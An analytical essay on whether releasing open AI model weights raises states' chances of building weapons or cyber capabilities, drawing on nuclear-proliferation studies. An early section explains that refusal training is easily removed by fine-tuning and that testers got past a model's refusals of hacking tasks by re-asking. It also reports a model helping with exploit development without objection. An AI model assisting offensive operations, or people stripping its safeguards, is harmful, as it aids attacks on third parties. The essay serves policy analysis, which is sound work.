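# Does releasing open model weights raise the odds that states build dangerous AI capabilities?

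## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained numerical parameters, so that anyone, including a defence ministry, can download, run and modify the models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins a timeline of important releases with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and most of the recent entries come from Chinese companies. The best open-weight models now match what the strongest commercial systems could do a few months earlier.

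The question is whether such releases raise the odds that states build dangerous capabilities. A dangerous capability here means a state's ability to use AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons work, for offensive cyber operations or for lethal military systems, or to build frontier AI (AI as strong as any that exists) for such ends. The answer may well differ between these domains, because software makes up much of what a state needs for a cyber operation but only a small part of what it needs for a nuclear weapon, which also requires materials such as enriched uranium.

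### What a release contains

A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous table of numbers, called weights, which the program uses to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds the model text and practice problems, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's abilities come from this training and are stored in the weights; nobody writes them in by hand. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the result of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who downloads the weights gets that result without paying for the training.

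Open-weight releases usually leave out what others would need to recreate the model. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that add the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. The best-known open models do not meet Lambert's definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A state that downloads such a model can use and alter it but cannot retrace how the developer built it, which limits how much the state learns about building the next one.

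A release also doesn't include compute, the chips and data centres needed to run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model of late 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about three terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip, so running it requires a cluster of chips. Smaller open models need less hardware but are less capable. On a general capability index, Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below. For comparison, the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points.

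### Why nobody can take a release back

With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor what people ask, filter the answers, ban accounts, repair a safeguard that fails or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the developer can do none of this to a downloaded model, because it runs on someone else's machine. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, within a month of its release in September 2026. The number of users may be smaller, since one user can download a file many times. But a state needs only one copy, and deleting the original would not remove the copies already downloaded.

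The safeguards inside the weights are not much sturdier. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and this refusal training works by adjusting the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a comparatively small set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts better ones. Someone who wants a model without refusals fine-tunes it on examples in which harmful requests get full answers. The refusals fade, while the underlying knowledge largely stays. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes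 weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless.

Testers often have not needed to go that far. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objection in a joint British and American evaluation.

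Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. This should be harder to undo than a refusal, because someone would have to teach the model the missing skill. But the removal had only a small effect. Constantin reports that the released version solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

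Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. So further training of weights that were already public raised the exploit score from a third to over 80%. Most states would struggle to assemble the engineers, practice environments and compute that Moonshot had for this. Still, a well-resourced owner can train a released model further, and may get more out of it than its test scores on the day of release suggest.

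### How far open models trail closed ones

"Near-frontier" here means that a model trails the strongest existing ones by months, not years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), meets this definition. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi's score was 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

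The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Averages vary less. The research group Epoch AI found a mean lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of around three months for October 2025. So the gap in general ability has stayed small but is not clearly shrinking.

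The cyber gap looks somewhat wider. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6.

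The later evidence doesn't fit the view that this gap is shrinking to zero. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured the newer GLM-5.3 on a different index. Because the tests differ, the two estimates don't establish that the gap has widened either.

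All these figures leave some things out. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Closed models also tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underrated them. The largest omission is weapons. A general index does not measure help with a pathogen or a warhead, and AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities.

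### Three separate claims

People who worry that open weights help states build dangerous capabilities may have any of three things in mind.

Open weights could affect what states build in three ways. The first is that a state gets a tool sooner. For example, a cyber unit might have AI assistance in 2026 that it would otherwise have had in 2028. The second is initiation, when a government starts a programme that it would not otherwise have started. (The nuclear literature calls the resulting effort "pursuit".) The third is acquisition, when a programme succeeds.

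Each can be true without the others. An intelligence agency that already breaks into foreign networks may replace its old tools with a downloaded model, which gets it the new tool sooner but starts no new programme. A government may start a weapons programme because a free model makes the job look easy, and then fail. A programme that began for unrelated reasons may succeed because a model helped its engineers solve a problem, so the release affected acquisition but not initiation.

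The claims also need different evidence. The lags above put a rough limit on how soon a free equivalent of today's best closed model might appear, but they do not show whether any government would change its plans as a result. Developers' safety tests have the same limitation. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This serious admission bears on whether a programme might succeed once a government has started it. Whether a government starts one depends on its enemies, allies, budget and leaders, which a test of the model cannot measure.

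### A change in odds, compared with what?

Suppose investigators found an open model on the computers of a weapons laboratory. This would show that the state used the model. It would not show that the release made a difference, because the laboratory might have managed with a different model, with a paid service or with none. The quantity of interest is the marginal effect, the difference between the world with the release and the same world without it:

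marginal effect = P(outcome by year *t*, with the release) − P(outcome by year *t*, without it)

"Outcome" can mean that a state starts a programme to build a dangerous capability or that it acquires the capability. The year matters because a release that only speeds up a programme raises the probability of the outcome by early dates but not by late ones. For example, if a programme that was coming anyway happens two years sooner because of a release, the effect on the probability may be large by 2028 and zero by 2040.

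The second term is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Zhang describes marginal risk as a central concept in assessments of AI misuse and notes that the shared baselines it requires are often hard to establish. Moonshot's exploit test shows how much depends on the baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, scored 81%, and by Moonshot's count a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. On this test, Kimi K3.1 Pro adds little to a world that already has V4.1-Flash, though it would add a lot to a world with no open models. One of the main points in dispute is how far such substitutes, meaning other routes to an equivalent capability, shrink the effect of a release.

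Even a sound estimate can mislead if it comes only as a ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 150 states have no programme of a certain kind, that each has a 0.2% chance of starting one in any given year, and that a release doubles this to 0.4%. The relative rise is 100%, but the absolute rise is only 0.2 percentage points, and each state still has a 99.6% chance of not starting a programme that year. Across all 150, the expected number of new programmes rises from 0.3 a year to 0.6, or about one extra every three years. If the release also raised one hostile state's chance from 40% to 44%, the relative rise for that state would be only 10%, but the absolute rise would be 4 percentage points, twenty times the rise for each of the others.

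The release may also affect how often programmes succeed. If one programme in ten succeeds, the 150 states produce 0.03 successes a year without the release and 0.06 with it. If the release also raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, the figure becomes 0.09, or about one success every eleven years. That is three times the figure without the release, although the number of programmes only doubled and the success rate rose by half. To judge a claim that the release makes success "twice as likely", a reader also needs to know the starting rate and what the capability can do. One extra success in a generation is a great deal if the weapon could kill millions.

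### Why compare with nuclear technology?

The AI record alone is too short to supply these numbers, because near-frontier open models have existed for only a few years and weapons programmes can take decades. The nuclear record is much longer. Since the 1950s, many countries have received civilian nuclear assistance, meaning technology, materials or know-how that one state passes to another for peaceful use. Like AI, nuclear technology is dual-use, since the knowledge needed to run a reactor also helps in building a bomb. Some recipients sought weapons and most did not, so researchers can compare the two groups. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that states receiving such assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, though later work disputes this result.

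The most obvious difference between nuclear assistance and open weights is who receives the help. Nuclear suppliers chose their partners, negotiated terms and could refuse. Any state can download open weights, including states that no supplier would have chosen. This changes the politics, and it also removes the comparison that the nuclear studies rely on, between states that received assistance and states that did not. When a developer publishes weights, every government gains access on the same day, so no group of states without access remains. Researchers can then compare only the years before and after a release, or states that have the chips and people to exploit the weights with states that do not.

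## Did civilian nuclear assistance make states more likely to seek the bomb?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely both to start weapons programmes and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. *Atomic Assistance* (Fuhrmann 2012) made the case at book length and blamed "Atoms for Peace" programmes, named after the 1950s American policy of offering other countries civilian nuclear technology.

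The argument depends on how much civilian and military nuclear work have in common. A bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and obtaining it is the hardest step. Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that a bomb requires, so an enrichment plant has to concentrate it. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the used fuel. Civilian programs use the same kinds of plants to enrich uranium for power reactors and to recover plutonium for use as reactor fuel.

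### What assistance leaves behind

Suppose a country with no nuclear industry signs an agreement with a supplier. Its physicists study abroad and come home able to design reactor cores and handle radioactive material. The supplier helps build a research reactor, which provides neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes but doesn't generate electricity. Running the reactor trains more people, and its used fuel contains some plutonium. After fifteen years, the country has a nuclear agency with laboratories, a budget and an experienced staff.

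Although none of this amounts to a weapons programme, it leaves less to do if the government later considers building a bomb, because many of the people and some of the buildings are already in place. The agency's record also gives leaders some confidence that it could succeed. In Fuhrmann's theory, assistance therefore lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme and raises its chance of success, whatever the supplier intended.

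Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes how often this happens but describes two further routes that analysts have proposed. A nuclear agency may lobby for a weapons programme to gain a bigger budget and more prestige, which would make such a programme more likely to start. A civilian programme also gives a government an innocent reason to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology abroad, which would mainly help a weapons programme that had already started.

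### When does a government start?

A simple inequality captures the decision. A government starts a programme if

*p* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the programme produces a working weapon. *B* is the benefit the government sees in having one, which may include deterring an enemy, gaining prestige or pleasing a faction at home. *C* is the expected cost, including money, scarce engineers, and the risk of sanctions or of an attack like Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor. *B* is multiplied by *p* because the government gets the benefit only if the programme succeeds, but it incurs *C* either way.

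Dividing both sides by *p* gives *B* > *C*/*p*, so a programme is worth starting only if its benefit exceeds *C*/*p*. In an invented example, a country without assistance has a 25% chance of success at a cost of 20 units, so the bomb must be worth more than 80 to its government. Assistance raises the chance to 40% and cuts the cost to 16, which lowers the threshold to 40. Assistance therefore changes the decision only for governments that value the bomb at between 40 and 80. Governments that value it more would start a programme anyway, but assistance makes them more likely to succeed.

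This is also why threats matter so much in Fuhrmann's account. Suppose the government that valued the bomb at 30 loses a border war and now values it at 60. That is still below the threshold of 80 without assistance, but above the threshold of 40 with assistance. In this example, the country needs both the assistance and the threat before it starts a weapons program.

The inequality is crude because it represents a government as one person making a calculation. It also allows only a yes or a no, although some states build up the ability to make a weapon and stop there. Finally, it doesn't separate the real chance of success from the chance leaders believe they have, which governs whether they start. Assistance that raised a government's confidence more than its competence would produce extra programmes, many of which would fail.

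### How Fuhrmann tested the theory

Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that states signed between 1950 and 2000. Each observation is one country in one year, such as India in 1960. Fuhrmann tested whether states that had received more assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme (initiation) or to acquire a weapon (acquisition).

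Simply comparing recipients with other states would mislead, because suppliers did not hand out assistance at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same agreements to study who got help, and found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies. The enemy of a supplier's enemy has at least one dangerous opponent, which is a reason to want a bomb with or without a reactor. Ignoring this would make the reactor appear to have an effect that the opponent caused.

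Researchers deal with this by adding controls, which are measures of the other likely causes, so that they compare states that are similar on those measures. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a parallel study, controls for income per person, industrial capacity, long-running rivalries, defence pacts with nuclear powers, democracy and openness to trade. But controls can remove only the differences they measure. A government that secretly wanted a bomb might have sought civilian agreements for that reason, and none of these controls would capture its ambition. The assistance might still have helped such a government succeed, but it would not be the reason the government started seeking the bomb.

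To test whether threats strengthen the effect, a model needs a term that multiplies the two causes together:

risk score = *a* + *b* × assistance + *c* × threat + *d* × (assistance × threat)

A higher score means a higher probability that a programme starts. Analysts commonly measure threat by militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. If *d* is positive, each extra agreement raises the risk more for a state with many disputes than for one with few, which matches Fuhrmann's finding. Fuhrmann wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the risk is greatest when a state accumulates assistance and then runs into an international crisis.

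### How big is "more likely"?

Fuhrmann describes recipients as "much more likely" to want nuclear weapons and to succeed in building them. But weapons programmes are very rare. In the data Kroenig used for 1945 to 2000, only 18 of 156 countries had one. That is about 18 starts in some 5,500 country-years without a programme, or a chance of roughly 0.3% a year for an average state.

Suppose, for illustration, that assistance tripled this annual chance to 1%. Over twenty years, a recipient's chance of starting a programme would rise from about 6% to 18%. Even with an effect that strong, more than four in five recipients would not start a programme in that time. This helps explain why people who look at the long list of peaceful recipients form such a different impression from people who look at the short list of nuclear powers.

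The effect of assistance also varied a lot between countries. It seems to have been almost zero in countries that had no use for a bomb, and most of the average effect seems to have come from a few countries under threat. If so, a supplier would learn more from looking at the particular country it was about to help than from the average across all recipients.

### Even training and research reactors?

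Most contentiously, Fuhrmann reports that even help suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training nuclear scientists or providing research or power reactors, raised the likelihood that a state would pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. According to the published summary of Fuhrmann's article, "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

In theory, civilian nuclear assistance should make states more likely to seek the bomb, because civilian programmes train people who understand neutrons, radiation and the chemistry of used fuel, and a weapons programme needs those people. Inspectors can count the fuel rods in a reactor and notice if some go missing, but trained people can move to weapons work. Fuhrmann points to North Korea and South Africa, whose scientists trained in the Soviet Union and the United States under civilian cooperation and later contributed to weapons programmes.

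These examples show that training can help a programme, but not that either government would not have sought the bomb without it. Training is cheap and widely available compared with a reactor, so a determined government might have found it elsewhere. Later researchers re-tested the wider result, which critics had challenged almost at once in an exchange with Fuhrmann, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig et al., 2010).

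### India: a research reactor and a test

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor near Mumbai that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. Heavy water slows neutrons but absorbs few of them, so a reactor can run on natural uranium, and India did not need an enrichment plant to fuel it. Engineers consider reactors of this type especially good for making weapons plutonium. CIRUS started up in July 1960 without International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which are inspections meant to detect any diversion of material to weapons.

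The case fits Fuhrmann's theory well. The reactor predated the test by fourteen years, and the staff of the atomic research centre that ran it later built the device. A bomb became more valuable to India after it received the assistance, because India lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested its own bomb two years later. India still presented its programme as civilian, officially describing the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

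The Canadian reactor, CIRUS, very likely brought India's test forward, perhaps by many years, but the case is much weaker evidence that India would never have had a bomb without it. Separating the plutonium also required a reprocessing plant, and India does not appear on Kroenig's list of states that received foreign help with one. India already had one reactor before CIRUS, and in 1985 it started up Dhruva, a larger research reactor of its own design. With that much ability, it could probably have produced the plutonium eventually without Canada's help.

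### Iran: help that outlasted an alliance

The United States gave Iran peaceful nuclear assistance from 1957 to 1979, while the two countries were allies. According to Fuhrmann, it wanted to strengthen the alliance and influence Iranian oil pricing. It supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers where operators can handle highly radioactive material remotely. The uses of hot cells include separating plutonium.

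Then the 1979 revolution brought an anti-American government to power, and it inherited the equipment. From 1988 to 1992, Iran secretly experimented with reprocessing fuel pellets that it had irradiated in the Tehran reactor. American assistance had ended nearly a decade before these experiments began.

This exposes a problem with choosing recipients carefully. A supplier can judge only the current government, but a reactor may run for half a century, and the people who learned to use it may work for almost as long. In the inequality, *p* and *C* stayed at the levels American help had set, while *B* changed with the regime and the long war against Iraq that followed.

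Still, Iran is a weaker case than India. The experiments did not lead to a weapon in the period Fuhrmann studied. Iran also had other suppliers. Kroenig reports that China and Pakistan helped Iran with reprocessing and enrichment between 1984 and 1995, and gives Pakistan's help much of the credit for Iran's later progress in enrichment. Fuhrmann claims only that American aid "indirectly" augmented the weapons effort, which seems right. Nothing in the episode shows that the aid made Iran's new rulers interested in weapons.

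### Kroenig's narrower claim

Kroenig, also a political scientist, looked only at sensitive nuclear assistance. A state receives this if another state helps it design or build nuclear weapons, gives it significant quantities of weapons-grade fissile material, or helps it build enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. (The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a basic device.) This definition excludes most civilian help, including training exchanges, uranium mining and reactor construction. By this definition, twelve states received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000, beginning with China in 1958 and Israel in 1959.

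The mechanism is more direct than Fuhrmann's, because a proven design lets engineers skip years of development and foreign specialists can teach skills that the drawings leave out. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. In 1958 Israel had a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission, and by 1967 it had assembled a bomb. The programme moved so fast that by the time American intelligence agencies grasped its extent, the United States had few ways left to stop it. Iraq, which received far less help, tried several methods of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 and failed with each before settling on another.

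Kroenig tested the effect of sensitive assistance with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state acquires a bomb in a given year if it does not already have one. In the model, each factor multiplies this chance by a fixed amount. The table shows the multiplier for sensitive assistance in four versions of the analysis, with 95% ranges calculated from Kroenig's reported coefficients and standard errors.

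| Comparison | Recipients' yearly chance of acquiring a bomb, relative to other states | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 28 times | 4 to 179 |
| With controls | 8 times | 2 to 28 |
| With controls, only states that already had a weapons programme | 4 times | 1.1 to 17 |
| Recipients matched with similar states | 13 times | 1.7 to 96 |

Controls shrink the estimate from 28 to 8, so much of the raw difference came from the kind of state that gets this help. The third row is the most useful for separating initiation from acquisition because it includes only states that had already started programmes. Its multiplier of 4 suggests that sensitive assistance helps programmes succeed and does not merely go to states that want a bomb, though the range only just excludes no effect.

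Three of the twelve states that received sensitive assistance (China, Israel and Pakistan) had a bomb by 2000, or 25%, compared with six of the roughly 145 other states, or about 4%. A state without such assistance had about a 0.1% chance of acquiring a bomb in an average year. Multiplying that by eight gives 0.8%, which raises the chance over twenty years from about 2% to 15%. North Korea received help from Pakistan in the 1990s and tested its first device in 2006, after the data end.

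Three successes are not many to build a statistical finding on. Kroenig's result held when he removed any one of China, Israel and Pakistan from the data, but it lost statistical significance when he removed any two. The coding also required some judgement, and Kroenig concedes that the line between sensitive and other assistance is "often fuzzy in practice". For example, his definition covers hot cells for reprocessing plants, yet he does not list the United States among Iran's suppliers. He presents Egypt as a state that wanted a bomb and could not find a supplier, but he also lists it as a recipient because of French help with reprocessing from 1980. I trust the direction of the result much more than its size.

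Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree about whether help with reactors makes states more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig found that states that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire them, and the difference was statistically significant in some versions of his model. He suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain this, since it offers states help with peaceful technology in return for giving up weapons. Fuhrmann found the opposite for the same kind of help. Kroenig recorded only whether a state had ever received such help, while Fuhrmann counted agreements. With only nine acquisitions in the whole period, that difference in measurement can be enough to change the result.

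If Fuhrmann is right, broad technical help can lead a threatened government to start a weapons programme, even when the help has nothing to do with weapons. Releasing a general-purpose AI model would give states that kind of broad help. If Kroenig is right, the danger comes from help with the hardest step, so a released model would matter mainly in fields where it can provide that help. This is easier to imagine for cyber operations than for bombs.

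## How well does the nuclear finding hold up?

Bluth and colleagues, including Kroenig, challenged Fuhrmann's article in 2010. Researchers have since re-tested the link between civilian nuclear help and proliferation using other measures of that help. One team found a narrower version of the link, while others found no clear link or argued that help sometimes hinders proliferation.

### Help from the International Atomic Energy Agency

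The IAEA is best known for its inspections, but it also runs projects that give member states training, equipment and visits from experts. Most of these projects have nothing to do with weapons. They help hospitals treat cancer with radiation, for example, or help farmers control insects. A smaller number concern the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium through making reactor fuel to handling the fuel after use.

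In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied this aid from 1972 to 2000 and found that states that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

A fuel-cycle project could bring a state closer to a weapon in three ways. Like other civilian help, it trains staff and gives the state an innocent reason to buy equipment. It also frees the government's own money and specialists for other work, even if nobody misuses the project.

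In one respect this supports Fuhrmann, because the aid was associated with more weapons programmes even though it came from an agency that exists partly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But in the same analysis, bilateral assistance, which is what Fuhrmann had counted, was no longer statistically significant. States that sign many bilateral agreements probably tend to receive IAEA projects as well, so when a model includes both, the association appears in whichever follows weapons programmes more closely, which here was fuel-cycle aid. This suggests that part of Fuhrmann's result came from help with the fuel cycle and not from cooperation in general. It doesn't prove that bilateral help had no effect, especially since Brown and Kaplow's data begin in 1972 and omit the early years of Atoms for Peace.

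### Which came first, the help or the ambition?

The causation could also run the other way, since a government may ask for fuel-cycle projects because it has already decided to build a bomb. Brown and Kaplow checked for this with a lagged test, which relates weapons programmes to the help that states received in earlier years, because a decision made in 1985 cannot have caused a project in 1980.

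This deals with the simplest kind of reverse causation but misses governments that plan ahead. Miller describes how Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon, with electricity as the main aim and plutonium as a side effect. Sweden seriously considered building a bomb but never started a full weapons programme. If it had, a dataset would have recorded the civilian programme first and the weapons programme later, even though Sweden was interested in weapons from the start.

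The states that received civilian nuclear help were never a random group, and this selection problem can create a large false effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 governments secretly want a bomb and have a 2% chance of starting a programme in any year, while the other 80 have a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that civilian help doesn't change these chances. The governments that want a bomb are keener to get help, so 15 of the 20 receive it, compared with 25 of the other 80. The average yearly chance is then about 0.8% among recipients and 0.26% among the rest. Recipients look about three times as likely to start a programme, even though the help had no effect.

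Donors may add to this bias. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a model in which donors knowingly help countries contemplating nuclear weapons, because working with a country's scientists reveals how good they are and so helps donors judge what else to offer in return for restraint. If donors often behave this way, help goes disproportionately to states that already have some interest in a bomb.

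Selection can also hide a real effect. If suppliers refuse the most dangerous customers, the remaining recipients will look peaceful. For example, the United States tried to stop Libya and Iran from building power reactors, and succeeded with Libya. Miller found little evidence that suppliers often did this, and both countries had already started weapons programmes by then.

The cleanest solution would be to assign assistance at random, which nobody can do. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from a Washington think tank, describes the same difficulty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Some countries joined the treaty because they had no interest in nuclear weapons, so their later restraint does not show that the treaty worked. Similarly, many peaceful countries accepted civilian help, and their later restraint does not show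 what effect the help had.

Selection may be a smaller problem for sensitive assistance. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that a supplier's strategic position mattered most in whether it provided such assistance. If suppliers acted mainly for their own reasons, the recipients' ambitions explain less of the pattern of assistance. Those ambitions must still explain some of it, since few governments would accept a bomb design unless they wanted nuclear weapons.

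### Do nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons programmes?

Miller studied a different kind of civilian activity, asking whether countries that were building or running power reactors were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. He counted a country as pursuing weapons if it took an important step towards one, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.

The raw figures for 1954 to 2000 depend on whether you count reactors still under construction. The numbers of weapons programmes below are calculated from Miller's rates.

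| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

When reactors under construction are counted, countries with an energy programme started weapons programmes at two and a half times the rate of others. The p-value is 0.10, so if there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Researchers usually want that figure to be one in twenty or less.

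When only operating reactors are counted, the difference reverses. The higher rate therefore comes entirely from countries that were still building their first reactors, which had three starts in only 188 country-years. Three starts are too few to support a firm conclusion. But if running a reactor gave governments the skills and confidence to seek a bomb, we would expect more starts after the reactors were running. The timing fits better with governments becoming interested in nuclear power and nuclear weapons at about the same time.

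One of those cases, Iran, is also doubtful. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, suspended the work during its war with Iraq, and started its weapons programme during that war. Without Iran, the result from a simple version of Miller's model is no longer close to statistical significance.

The histories of individual countries don't suggest a strong link either. Miller lists 28 countries that had energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Only five countries started an energy programme before a weapons programme, and of those only Argentina had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan started their weapons programmes first.

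Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build even without an energy programme. After controlling for industrial capacity and income, Miller got an odds ratio of 1.4 for energy programmes, meaning 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. Odds and probabilities are nearly the same for events this rare, so a country with a 0.20% yearly chance without an energy programme would have about a 0.28% chance with one. The odds ratio for industrial capacity in the same model was 7.24, which would raise the same 0.20% chance to about 1.4%.

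Miller ran nine main models, using three definitions of an energy programme and three sets of controls. Seven gave a negative estimate, meaning that energy programmes were associated with slightly less pursuit of nuclear weapons, and none was statistically significant. He left cooperation agreements and sensitive assistance out of the controls because an energy programme might lead to weapons by bringing in such help, and controlling for it could have hidden part of that effect.

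These results are evidence against a large effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power and could easily miss a real effect, because both reactors and weapons programmes are rare. A simple 95% range for the odds ratio, calculated from the raw counts of four starts in one group and eleven in the other, runs from about 0.8 to 8. Miller replies that low power would be more worrying if his estimates were large and positive, whereas most are small and negative. That is fair, but a small estimate based on so few cases could still be some way from the true value.

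The figures for acquisition are even more fragile. Among countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight without one (37.5%). An international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor in North Korea in the early 2000s but never finished it. If Miller had counted this as an energy programme, the success rates would have been 50% and 28.5%, which triples the gap.

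### Why a reactor might hold a government back

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that it also makes building one politically harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

Part of the political difficulty is that a secret weapons programme is easier to detect in a country that is building power reactors. Such a country buys equipment from foreign companies, employs scientists whom others can watch and usually accepts inspectors. All this attracts foreign intelligence agencies and gives them information to collect.

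Miller tested this idea using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 14.8% of the time if the country had a nuclear energy programme, and 51.5% of the time if it did not. But they overestimated it 48.1% of the time if the country had an energy programme, and 15.2% of the time if it did not, so they were not much more accurate for countries with energy programmes. Energy programmes therefore seem to have made American analysts more suspicious but not much better informed. Declassified documents may also be an unrepresentative sample, and several assessments of the same country are not really independent.

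Still, suspicion alone can lead to pressure. Between 1945 and 2000, countries pursuing nuclear weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of country-years if they had a nuclear energy programme and 8.9% if they did not. The difference remained after Miller controlled for whether the country was an American ally or adversary and for the tougher sanctions laws after 1976.

Iraq shows that the absence of a reactor could mislead analysts. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that a weapon by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a substantial reactor fairly soon. Iraq instead worked on enriching uranium, largely in secret, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the Gulf War interrupted this work. Israel and North Korea also made substantial progress towards a weapon without a nuclear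 energy programme.

The other political difficulty is that sanctions do more harm to a country with a nuclear energy programme. Most power reactors run on fuel rods containing enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve countries made these rods. A country that imports its fuel can lose part of its electricity supply if its suppliers object to its other activities.

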